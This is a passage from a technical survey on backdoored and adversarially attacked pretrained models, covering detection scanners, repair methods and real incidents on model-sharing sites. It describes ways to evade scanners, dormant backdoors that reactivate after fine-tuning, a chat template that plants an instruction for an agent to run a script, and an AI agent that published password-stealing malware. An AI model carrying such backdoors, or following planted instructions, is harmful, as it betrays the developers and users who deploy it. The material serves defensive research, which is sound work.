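The DECREE scanner found 330 of 333 tampered encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. For backdoors aimed at a target image, Feng and colleagues included only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, and weaker backdoors may be harder to find. An attacker can also train the encoder to produce less similar outputs for images with the trigger. In one test this evaded DECREE, but the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. Feng and colleagues warn that DECREE may also miss triggers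 that spread across the whole image.

### Tests on a dormant backdoor

Poison-then-Hide combines such a trigger with a backdoor that stays dormant until fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and DECREE on five released encoders, and neither scanner flagged any of them. After fine-tuning activated the backdoor, DECREE still flagged none. Neural Cleanse flagged one but named the wrong class, and the real target wasn't among its five most suspicious classes. Neither scanner flagged any of ten clean models, but that doesn't show they can detect tampering.

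The scanners probably had little to reconstruct at release, because the trigger had almost no effect then. The trigger worked after fine-tuning, but both scanners look for a compact patch, and the real trigger was a faint pattern over the whole image. But the sample was only five models, and a scanner that caught 45% of such models would miss all five about one time in 20.

Jin and colleagues also tried DeDe, which checks each input instead of the model. DeDe trains a decoder to rebuild an image from its representation and rejects images whose reconstruction is very different from the original. On one type of encoder, it seemed to cut the attack success rate from 87.05% to 17.68% only because it rejected most inputs, both clean and triggered. It kept just 21.19% of clean images, and the attack still succeeded on 95.56% of the triggered images that got through.

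*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) did much better. It is designed for companies that pay someone else to adapt CLIP by prompt tuning, which leaves both of CLIP's encoders frozen and trains a small network to adjust the written descriptions for each picture before CLIP compares the two. A dishonest supplier can put a backdoor in that network, which a scan of the encoders would miss.

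The scanner tests the whole classifier. For each class c, it searches for a faint pattern δ over the entire image that maximises the average of

$$s_c(x+\delta) - \max_{k\neq c}\, s_k(x+\delta),$$

where s_k is the model's score for class k and no pixel may change by more than 4/255 of its range. The images x are 1,000 unlabelled pictures unrelated to the task. A class looks suspicious if the pattern works on new images and the search found it easily. The scanner combines these two measures into one score per class, and flags the model if any class scores at least two standard deviations above the average. With only two classes, this default rule could never flag anything, because neither of two scores can be more than one standard deviation from their average.

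Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 40 tampered models and 10 clean ones. It judged 38 of the tampered models and 9 of the clean ones correctly. Its AUC was 0.973, while Neural Cleanse, at 0.495, did no better than guessing. The errors occurred on aircraft types, textures and satellite images, where the model itself had trouble telling classes apart. Training on correctly labeled images with the reconstructed pattern cut the average attack success rate from 84.37% to 6.10% without reducing accuracy.

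When Jin and colleagues adapted CLIP-Inspector to Poison-then-Hide, it flagged all five CLIP models, and the repair reduced the attack success rate to 2.15%. About 2% of the test images belonged to the target class anyway, so the repair had practically removed the backdoor. But the repaired models classified 95.07% of satellite images correctly, while the released ones had performed close to chance, so the researchers had evidently scanned the models after fine-tuning. The result doesn't show that CLIP-Inspector can find the backdoor in a newly downloaded encoder. The test also included no clean CLIP models, so it didn't measure how often the scanner raises false alarms.

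The search for a pattern doesn't seem to require CLIP, but both teams tested the scanner only on CLIP models. The scanner needs a list of possible target classes, and Jindal and colleagues haven't tested it on triggers defined by meaning, such as a particular kind of object in the scene.

### Scanners for language models

Reconstructing a trigger is much harder in text than in images. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers, and a scanner can't change one word gradually into another as it can with colours. There is also no short list of classes to try as the target.

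*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) avoids most of this search by getting the model to repeat its training data. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. Backdoored models often respond with whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings and picks out recurring strings.

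It then places each candidate string before ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. A backdoored model's attention, which determines how much each token influences the processing of the others, tends to handle the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and sharply different from the output without it. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

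*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed harmful output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. When the backdoor made the model write insecure code, whose wording varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged a tenth of clean models would still have about a one in four chance of flagging none of the 13, and on a large public repository it would probably raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

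Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. The scanner may also miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, which lets owners identify their models.

Triggers defined by meaning are a bigger gap. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting and not Microsoft's full procedure, but it suggests that the scanner's first step would often produce nothing useful for the later steps. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal representations, with the harmful action already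 known. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Another approach reconstructs the attacker's output along with the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a scan of 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. The scanner adds the reconstructed trigger to ordinary prompts and scores each model by how often it produces the reconstructed output. Every backdoor in the test had a fixed sentence as its output, so the test doesn't cover harder cases, such as backdoors that produce insecure code. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a backdoored model with reinforcement learning until it can state its own trigger.

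### Reading the weights

All of these scanners run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger in the weights alone. The tester needs a trustworthy original model and several clean models fine-tuned from it. The method therefore suits checking a modified version of a well-known model, but not the original.

Let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix, and x_k the representation of token k when it reaches that matrix in the original model. The method measures how strongly the change acts on each token, then compares the result with clean models:

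$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k\rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of the same measurement for that token across pairs of clean models. The comparison is essential because any fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly. If one token measures 20 and its clean average is 19 with a standard deviation of 2, its score is only 0.5. A token that measures 9, with a clean average of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, scores 6 and is far more suspicious.

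For all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. Khilar then attacked his own method by adding the trigger's measurement to the attacker's training loss as a penalty, and the method failed on both backdoors he tried. It also failed on all eight models in which he kept the backdoor out of the early layers and filled those layers with noise of a normal size. The backdoors still worked every time, so an attacker who knew the method could evade it without weakening the backdoor. Khilar's tests used a simple artificial task, and he makes no claim about models much larger than a billion weights.

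### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. "Efficient" means that the test finishes in a practical amount of time as models grow. For every such test D, the difference

$$\big|\Pr[D(\theta_{backdoored}) = 1] - \Pr[D(\theta_{clean}) = 1]\big|$$

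is negligible, where D outputs 1 to flag a model. A test that flags 5% of clean models would therefore flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones. Reconstructing the trigger is no way around this, because anyone who found it could run the model and confirm the backdoor.

According to Khilar's summary, the result covers two kinds of two-layer network that process the input through random features. A clean network of this type already contains random numbers, so the attacker can replace them with numbers that look random but hide a secret pattern. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a direction in noisy data that depends on only a few variables (sparse PCA). For the other, it assumes that a problem from cryptography called continuous learning with errors is hard. If someone found fast solutions to these problems, the guarantee would no longer hold.

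These networks are far simpler than the models developers download, but Khilar cites later work by Choudhary and colleagues that extends the result to pretrained image models, including vision transformers. Bogdanov and colleagues went further for one class of deep networks, describing backdoors that even a tester with unlimited computing power can't detect.

All three results assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. A dishonest maker of pretrained models could do that, so no scanner can guarantee that a model from an untrusted source is clean. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has less control. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that such an attacker can install only backdoors that training can learn, and that a tester with the weights can reconstruct any such backdoor. Most published attacks install their backdoors through training, so the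 proofs don't show that those backdoors are impossible to find.

For now, an attacker hardly needs cryptography, since a dormant backdoor or a training penalty aimed at a known scanner has been enough to avoid detection in tests. The proofs concern detection, not removal, so they don't rule out a repair that developers apply to every downloaded model, whether or not it looks suspicious.

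## Which training and repair methods reduce the danger?

Several training and repair methods work well in tests, and developers can apply them to every downloaded model, whether or not they suspect tampering. The best method against altered inputs cut the average attack success rate from about 74% to 7% on one network, with little loss of accuracy on most tasks. Backdoors are harder to remove permanently: some repairs worked well on older attacks, but a Poison-then-Hide backdoor partly came back when the developer trained the repaired model further.

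### Disturbing the input

An altered image depends on many small, precise changes, so random damage may stop it from fooling the model. In 2018, Wang and colleagues tried removing randomly chosen pixels before giving an image to the model, repeating this three times per image and taking the majority answer. On their face model, removing about 40% of the pixels cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 92.6% to 30.3%, but accuracy fell from 98.55% to 91.4%. Untargeted attacks still succeeded 92.47% of the time.

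Removing just 2% of the pixels lowered the iris model's accuracy from 88.27% to 51.93%, and targeted attacks still succeeded 55.5% of the time.

This method needs no retraining, so a developer can add it to a system already in use. However, an attacker who knows about it can remove random pixels while making the altered image, and so find changes that still work when pixels are missing.

Random noise can also weaken a faint backdoor trigger. On one set of satellite images, Jin and colleagues' attack succeeded 93.88% of the time without added noise, and the model's accuracy was 89.50%. Moderate noise cut the attack's success rate to 36.27% but also lowered accuracy to 74.13%. Stronger noise cut the success rate to 4.00% and accuracy to 50.80%.

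### Retraining away from the public model

The attacker makes an altered image by matching representations in the public model. Wang and colleagues therefore unfroze every layer and retrained the fine-tuned model so that its representations differed from the public model's. Training still minimised the ordinary loss, but under the condition

$$\sum_x \big\lVert\, |W| \odot \big(T_K(x) - S_K(x)\big)\big\rVert_2 > D,$$

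where T_K(x) and S_K(x) are the public and fine-tuned models' representations of a training image x at layer K, and D is the required distance. |W| lists the total size of the weights leading out of each neuron, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so differences in influential neurons count for more.

Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee protection, because retraining helps only if it moves the representations of the altered image and the target image differently. Suppose both images have the representation (1, 3) in the public model. If retraining added 5 to both numbers for every image, the two images would still share a representation, now (6, 8). The condition could be met, but the model would still give them the same label.

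In the tests, this method usually stopped targeted attacks. On faces, their success rate fell from 92.6% to 30.87%, about the same as with pixel removal, but accuracy fell by only about three points, to 95.69%. On irises, targeted success fell from 100% to 12.6%, and accuracy rose from 88.27% to 91.0%. Untargeted attacks remained a serious problem, succeeding 91.45% of the time on faces and 94.83% on irises. An altered image that no longer matches the target's representation may still be far enough from its own class to be misclassified.

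The researchers' test for identifying the pretrained model also failed on the retrained models. The main drawback was that training the face model took two hours instead of several minutes. Wang and colleagues saw no clear way around the defence, because an attacker without the developer's data can't reproduce the retraining. But they tested it only against their own attack, and some later attacks work on models whose weights have changed throughout.

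They also proposed an ensemble that combines, by vote, the answers of several models built from different pretrained models. An image made for one public model might not fool the others. They reported no test results, and an attacker could try to match the target's representation in all the public models at once. Earlier work by He and colleagues had fooled ensembles with a similar joint search, although their attacker knew every model's weights.

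### Starting from random weights

Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, went further and discarded the pretrained weights entirely. They had found that attacks based on the public model succeeded less often the further a fine-tuned model was from it. A model trained from scratch was hardly affected, but it was also much less accurate. Their method, Renofeation, starts from random weights and uses the pretrained model only as an example to imitate. It adds to the ordinary loss a penalty proportional to

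$$\sum_{l} \lVert f_l(x,\theta) - f_l(x,\theta_0)\rVert_2^2,$$

where f_l is the representation at layer l, θ stands for the new model's weights and θ₀ for the pretrained ones.

The penalty teaches the new model useful features, but it compares the two models only on the developer's training images. The new model can respond differently to other inputs, including altered ones. Renofeation also drops random features during training and averages the weights from different points in training to keep the new model from copying the old one too closely.

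The table gives accuracy, then attack success rate, for ResNet-18. Any wrong answer counts as a success, but the rate includes only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Training method | Dogs | Birds | Indoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.84% / 89.36% | 77.67% / 50.33% | 75.37% / 54.75% |
| Fine-tuning with the imitation penalty (DELTA) | 84.39% / 95.65% | 78.75% / 58.83% | 78.36% / 79.71% |
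| Training from scratch | 70.77% / 5.99% | 69.76% / 6.14% | 59.93% / 6.73% |
| Renofeation | 78.11% / 9.83% | 79.03% / 3.41% | 76.79% / 11.08% |

Random starting weights provide much of the protection. On dog pictures, they reduced DELTA's attack success rate from 95.65% to 37.93%, and the two measures against close copying reduced it further, to 9.83%. Performance fell most on dogs because all the dog pictures came from ImageNet, which the pretrained model had already learned from, and the developer's small dataset wasn't enough to transfer all of that skill to the new model.

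Renofeation can lose more accuracy when training data is scarce. With a third of the training images, it was 74.13% accurate on dogs, compared with 81.80% for DELTA and 44.98% for training from scratch. Renofeation also took at least three times as many training steps as ordinary fine-tuning.

Chin and colleagues didn't test Renofeation against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could use Renofeation to train a substitute model on similar data, then make altered images for the substitute instead of the public model.

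### Keeping only the weights the task needs

A less drastic approach keeps part of the pretrained model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReMoS*, reasoned that a developer's task uses only some of what a pretrained model has learned, and that the rest carries weaknesses without much benefit. Their method runs the developer's data through the pretrained model and counts how often each neuron is active. A weight's relevance is the sum of the counts for the two neurons it connects. ReMoS then ranks every weight by relevance and by size, and gives it the score

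$$\text{score} = \text{relevance rank} - \text{size rank}.$$

The method scores each weight by subtracting its size rank from its relevance rank. It keeps the weights with the highest scores, resets the others to zero and fine-tunes as usual. For example, a weight ranked 8 for relevance and 3 for size scores 5, while one ranked 3 for relevance and 9 for size scores −6. The second is the better one to reset because it matters to the pretrained model but not to the developer's task. Calculating the scores took only a few minutes.

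In image models, ReMoS reduced errors from one kind of altered input by 75% to 78% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and lost less than 2% of accuracy. It reduced errors from latent backdoors by 86%. Removing the smallest weights instead barely affected either attack, which suggests the weaknesses were mainly in larger weights.

Zhang and colleagues found Renofeation less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, especially with a larger network. But they trained every method for 30,000 steps, a third as many as Chin and colleagues had used for Renofeation, so the comparison probably understates its accuracy.

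Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, argue that neuron activity is a poor guide to which weights a task needs. Their tool, SeaM, searches for the smallest set of weights that still performs the task, by minimising the classification loss plus a penalty on the share of weights kept. The resulting models kept about 10% of the original weights on average and inherited 57% fewer weaknesses than models that reused all the weights. This reduction isn't necessarily worse than ReMoS's, because the tests differed.

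ReMoS and SeaM both assume that weaknesses lie mostly in weights the new task doesn't need. Poison-then-Hide may violate this assumption, because it trains the backdoor together with the expected task. Jin and colleagues didn't include either method in the seven defences they tried.

### Choosing a robust pretrained model

The maker of a pretrained model can also reduce its weaknesses before release through adversarial training, which minimises

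$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

For each training image x with label y, adversarial training first searches for the alteration δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the model's error. It then adjusts the weights θ so that the model still predicts y. The model learns to rely less on fragile details, but usually loses some accuracy on unaltered images.

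This robustness can carry over to the developer's model. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, altered images were least effective against models built on an adversarially trained encoder. The developer gets useful protection without paying for the expensive training, but has to trust the encoder's maker, since adversarial training doesn't rule out a backdoor.

Adversarial training during fine-tuning helped less in Chin and colleagues' tests. It cut the success rate of attacks on DELTA from 58.83% to 16.77% on birds, but only from 95.65% to 85.86% on dogs. They used a weak, three-step search for harmful alterations, so training with a stronger search might have helped more.

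### Removing a backdoor

Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean images, so it fails if the backdoor uses neurons that the ordinary task also needs. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) note in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* that existing pruning methods often fail to identify the weights responsible for a backdoor, and they propose a new way to find them.

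Distillation can instead copy a suspect encoder's useful abilities into a new one. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, call their version MIMIC. The new encoder F′ starts from random weights and learns from the suspect encoder F on a small set of clean images, minimising

$$\big(1 - \cos(F(x), F'(x))\big) + \lambda_1 L_{contrast} + \lambda_2 L_{attention}.$$

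The first term matches the encoders' final representations. The second teaches F′ to represent two versions of the same image alike and different images differently. The third makes the layers of both encoders respond to the same parts of an image, with more weight on layers that share more information with the final representation.

Starting fresh with clean images didn't keep the backdoor out when only the first two terms were used, and the attack success rate was still 69.04%. The full method cut the average success rate of BadEncoder from 97.67% to 8.14% across six combinations of pretraining data and task, while average accuracy stayed at about 76%. Fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate to 20.99%, but accuracy fell to 69.64%. Fine-tuning the encoder on the clean images without pruning gave similar results, 17.54% and 68.17%, so pruning added little.

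Han and colleagues also used DECREE's reconstructed trigger to repair the encoders, but the attack still succeeded 78.10% of the time. A reconstruction can evidently be accurate enough to detect a backdoor but not to remove it.

MIMIC was also tested against an attacker who knew how it worked and trained the encoder so that MIMIC's measure would not distinguish the backdoor from ordinary knowledge. This attack succeeded only 33.29% of the time before repair and 11.88% afterwards. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one strategy, which the defence's own designers devised. The encoders were also small, and training a large one from random weights on a few thousand images would probably be much harder.

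MIMIC's effect on clean encoders is less certain. Han and colleagues report a small loss of accuracy on two tasks and a large gain on the third. But the three accuracies after treatment are identical to those for tampered encoders, so they may not come from a separate experiment.

### Backdoors that return after repair

Jin and colleagues tested whether repairs lasted when a developer kept training the model. They used ResNet50 and satellite images, as in their main test. Their version of MIMIC relied on a separate reference encoder, either one known to be clean or a pruned copy of the suspect encoder. The table shows the success rate of Poison-then-Hide after fine-tuning. With no repair, it was 87.05%.

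| Repair | Model repaired | Right after repair | After further clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Released encoder | 0.16% | 60.46% |
| Fine-pruning | Fine-tuned model | 20.13% | 47.63% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Released encoder | 0.33% | 19.93% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Released encoder | 3.80% | 47.49% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Fine-tuned model | 0.33% | 6.70% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Fine-tuned model | 2.89% | 25.06% |

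The low rates right after repairing the released encoder are little evidence that the repairs worked, because the backdoor was still dormant and succeeded only 0.01% of the time before any repair. The rates after further training are more informative. All are below 87.05%, so the repairs helped somewhat, but only MIMIC with a clean reference on the fine-tuned model came close to removing the backdoor. Results with a pruned reference varied greatly between runs.

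Pruning the fine-tuned model reduced its accuracy from 92.87% to 61.69%, so a developer would have to retrain it. Retraining restored the accuracy but also much of the backdoor. Jin and colleagues report no accuracy figures for MIMIC, so similar damage may explain some of its low rates right after repair.

These results don't show that Han and colleagues' original method would fail in the same way. That method gives the new encoder random weights, while Jin and colleagues seem to have repaired the suspect encoder itself, which could leave traces of the backdoor in its weights. Jin and colleagues' version also has a practical problem, because a developer who has a clean encoder of the same kind could fine-tune that one instead.

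*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks via Trigger Reconstruction and Model Hardening* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents MARTINI, a defense designed for both fixed triggers and ones that vary with the image. It reconstructs images that set off the backdoor and trains the model to label them correctly. MARTINI did worse in Jin and colleagues' test, reducing accuracy from 92.21% to 61.97% while leaving the attack success rate at 99.85%. Further training on clean data restored accuracy to 91.83%, but the attack still succeeded 81.50% of the time. The reconstructed images probably didn't resemble those with the real trigger. Jin and colleagues describe the repaired model as fine-tuned, but its starting figures match those of the encoder before they hid the backdoor, so it is unclear which model they tested.

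A repair may not last, because suppressing a response doesn't necessarily remove its cause. In the last stage of Poison-then-Hide, the attacker performs a kind of repair by using the real trigger to train the response away, but clean fine-tuning brings it back. A developer who has to reconstruct the trigger is in a worse position than the attacker. CLIP-Inspector's repair reduced the attack's success rate on CLIP models to about chance, but that rate was measured right after the repair, so it doesn't show whether the repair lasts.

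Training fewer weights doesn't necessarily keep the backdoor dormant either. When Jin and colleagues used LoRA to adapt an encoder to house-number data, the attack succeeded 54.98% of the time, about the same as the 54.10% after full fine-tuning. The LoRA figure comes from a single run.

### Newer repairs

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes a method that reconstructs the trigger's effect inside the model instead of the trigger itself. It looks for a class that the model will predict after an unusually small change in its internal representation, then uses that change in fine-tuning to remove the backdoor. This could help with triggers that are hard to reconstruct as images. *UPGP* (2026) reports that another repair method reduced attack success rates by an average of 96.34 percentage points across six attack scenarios,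 without harming performance on the main task.

Standard defences have trouble with backdoors that activate only after a model is compressed. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair for both these and ordinary backdoors. It reports that the repair works with only 0.1% of the clean data, for example 50 images from a dataset of 50,000.

### Repairing language models

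ReMoS also works on language models, but less well. Zhang and colleagues tested it on BERT and RoBERTa sentiment classifiers that contained backdoors from either ordinary poisoned data or Kurita and colleagues' prepared attack. ReMoS reduced errors on trigger inputs by an average of 50% for the ordinary backdoors and 61% for the prepared ones, while accuracy fell by about 3%. Removing the smallest weights had almost no effect.

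Individual results varied widely around the averages. For the prepared attack on RoBERTa, ReMoS reduced the error rate from 93.93% to 18.07% in one test, but only from 96.53% to 85.91% in another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to repair because they have more spare weights and because a trigger word stands out more than a mark on a picture. For text altered without a backdoor, errors fell by 40%.

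These models only classify text, and BERT has about 110 million weights, so the results are weak evidence for how to repair a coding agent with billions of weights. The countermeasures described earlier for harmful training data don't solve this problem, because most of them act during the training that would cause the harm, and a downloaded model may already contain the backdoor.

### The methods compared

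| Attack | Method | Effect | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images of faces | Random pixel removal | Targeted success fell from 92.6% to 30.3% | About 7 points of accuracy | Untargeted attacks; noise-sensitive models |
| Altered images of faces | Retraining away from the public model | Targeted success fell from 92.6% to 30.87% | About 3 points of accuracy; two hours of training | Untargeted attacks still succeeded 91.45% of the time |
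| Altered images, five tasks | Renofeation | Average success of 6.87%, against 74.27% with DELTA | At least three times the training steps; 6 points of accuracy on dogs | Loses more accuracy when data is scarce |
| Altered images and latent backdoors | ReMoS | 63% to 86% fewer errors | Less than 2% of accuracy | Much less effective on some language models |
| Untargeted altered images | Adversarially trained encoder | Success well below 30% after full fine-tuning | Expensive pretraining; usually some accuracy | Weaker protection with LoRA; no protection from a dishonest maker |
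| BadEncoder | MIMIC | Average success fell from 97.67% to 8.14% | A small set of clean images; training a new encoder | An adapted version let Poison-then-Hide return |
| Poison-then-Hide | Pruning after fine-tuning | Success fell from 87.05% to 20.13% | 31 points of accuracy | Success rose to 47.63% after further training |
| Poison-then-Hide | MARTINI | No reduction right after repair | 30 points of accuracy until further training | Success was still 81.50% after further training |

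## Are these attacks a danger in practice, and what do standards require?

Researchers have fooled real products with these attacks, but as of early December 2026, no public report confirms that an attacker has released a pretrained model with a backdoor in its weights. Criminals use model-sharing sites, but in the known cases they hid malware alongside a model or in place of one. Security guidance identifies the risk from pretrained models, but the EU's legal requirement to address it covers only some products and doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

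### Fine-tuned models in Android apps

Wang, Yao and colleagues attacked models they had built themselves from commercial tutorials, whereas Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, attacked models inside finished products. Huang and Chen collected 63,112 Android apps from Google Play and found 394 that contained models in Google's TensorFlow Lite format. Of these, 280 used only Google's unmodified tools for detecting faces, barcodes and text. Of the remaining 114 apps, 53 contained models fine-tuned from a public one, and the attack worked on 38 of them (71.7%).

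Anyone can unpack such an app and read its model, but an attacker can't train the model in that file format or calculate directly how to fool it. Huang and Chen therefore compared each model with public ones, layer by layer, to find which one the developer started from and which layers had changed. They then fine-tuned their own copy of the public model in the same way, to distinguish the class they wanted to attack from the one the app most easily confused with it. Images altered to fool this copy often fooled the app too.

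A skin cancer app misclassified 47 of 50 altered pictures of melanoma, in one example labelling the skin as healthy. A traffic sign app misread 38 of 50 stop signs. An app that reads out the value of banknotes, which could help people with impaired sight, got 28 of 50 wrong.

The skin cancer app was the easiest of the three to fool, even though its developer had retrained every layer. Retraining probably gave little protection because the attackers could see how the developer had trained the model and copy the method. In a laboratory test on pictures of flowers, the attack succeeded 48% of the time when the developer had trained only the last layer, and 56% to 66% of the time when the developer had also trained 10 to 60 of the layers below it.

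The 71.7% is a share of apps, not images, so the banknote reader counts as fooled even though it resisted 22 of the 50 pictures. Huang and Chen attribute the 15 failures to missing label files and too little data on rare tasks, so the failures don't show that those apps were safer. Huang and Chen suggest encrypting the label file, disguising the layer names or running the model in secure hardware. These measures make a model harder to copy, but an attacker who already has a good copy can fool the model just as easily.

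The study shows that the apps were vulnerable, not that anyone was attacking them. It's hard to see what a criminal would gain by altering a patient's own photograph of a mole.

### PoisonGPT

PoisonGPT, a well-known example of a tampered language model on a public site, was a demonstration. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe editing GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. In 2023 they uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing.

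They argue that standard benchmarks would not catch such an edit, because the two models' accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, differed by only 0.1%. But there was little reason to expect a false answer about the Moon to affect accuracy on that test. A history test might have caught the edit if it included that question.

The demonstration probably did little harm. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the model had just over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh thought most of the downloads came from people who knew about the edit, and that nobody was likely to have used the model in a product. The model's page warned that it was for research and did not come from EleutherAI, but did not mention the false fact. Huynh and Hardouin's company was promoting a product for proving where models come from,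 so it had a commercial reason to publicise the danger.

### Malicious software on model-sharing sites

A downloaded model usually comes with other files, some of which can contain programs. Microsoft distinguishes malicious code in these files, which can run as soon as someone loads the model, from harmful behaviour the model has learned. Malware scanners are the first defence against malicious code, but a backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, so there is no code for them to detect.

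Attackers have repeatedly used malicious code. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face posing as small Qwen2 test models, with more than 32,000 downloads in total. The most popular one contained no model, only a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer if the user had allowed the download to execute its own code. Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed it. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000.

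Refusing to run such code is sensible but not always enough. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. Publishing malicious repositories may also be getting easier to automate. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) describes an AI agent that published fake models designed to steal passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and the investigators found no real victims.

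The known cases closest to a backdoor in a language model involve the chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models in the GGUF format, downloaded 2,428 times in total. In one group, a trigger phrase made the template insert a false instruction for an agent to download and run a script. In the other, the attacker hid a Windows trojan at the end of the model file and later changed the template so that the model asked users to run a command to unpack it.

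The weights did not cause either attack, though someone who saw only the conversation could easily mistake either one for a backdoor in the weights. Düzgün's tool can remove the malicious parts without changing the weights. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face disabled the five models but that a copy of one remained on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

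### Why there is no confirmed backdoor in the weights

Barracuda's *PoisonGPT* stated in September 2025 that there was no confirmed case of attackers releasing a poisoned model to the public. The 2026 reports don't change this. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* claims that backdoored models have already appeared in the wild, but its example is PoisonGPT, which was a demonstration. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* covers another demonstration, by the security firm CertiK.

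Attackers may not need backdoors yet, because malicious code in a model works as soon as someone loads it. A backdoor for a downstream task works only if a developer fine-tunes and deploys the model and the trigger then reaches it.

It's also possible that such backdoors exist and nobody has noticed. Düzgün searched for malicious templates and hidden bytes, so his scan would not have found them. Microsoft tested its scanner on models that its own researchers had backdoored, so the results don't show how common backdoors are in public models. The malware campaigns show that many people download models from unknown accounts, so an attacker could distribute a backdoor the same way.

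### Products built on the same models

A backdoor in a popular pretrained model could affect many products at once, including some whose users don't know which model they depend on. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, which the programming tools company Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued the pretraining, fine-tuned the model briefly on examples and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning.

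There is no evidence that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor. If it did, the survival rates in Zhan and colleagues' experiments would be a poor guide to the backdoor's effect on Composer 2, because the developer in those experiments didn't continue the pretraining and used much smaller models.

The Android apps were also built on a small number of public models. Of the 56 fine-tuned models that Huang and Chen identified, 24 came from two versions of MobileNet, an image model designed for phones, and 17 came from DeepLabv3, which divides a picture into regions. An attacker looking for vulnerable apps would therefore have few public models to check. A single backdoored model, if widely adopted, could reach otherwise unrelated products.

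### OWASP's recommended measures

OWASP's entry on transfer learning attacks recommends using trusted training data and monitoring it, isolating models, applying differential privacy and auditing security regularly. Each can help with some attacks, but none reliably removes a backdoor the developer has inherited.

Trusted data protects against a dishonest data supplier, but it doesn't make a tampered model safe. Some backdoors survive fine-tuning on clean data, and others, such as the one in Poison-then-Hide, become active because of it.

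By isolation, OWASP means measures such as keeping the training and deployment environments separate. This makes it harder for an intruder to move from one to the other, but a developer who deploys a backdoored model moves the backdoor across with it. Restricting what the deployed model can do is more useful. A coding agent that can't reach outside servers can't upload a password file to one, even if its weights contain a backdoor.

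The guarantee of differential privacy weakens quickly as an attacker adds poisoned examples, just as it does when a private record appears several times. Leaving out the small term δ, the limit for k poisoned examples is

$$\Pr[\text{success with } k \text{ examples}] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{success with none}].$$

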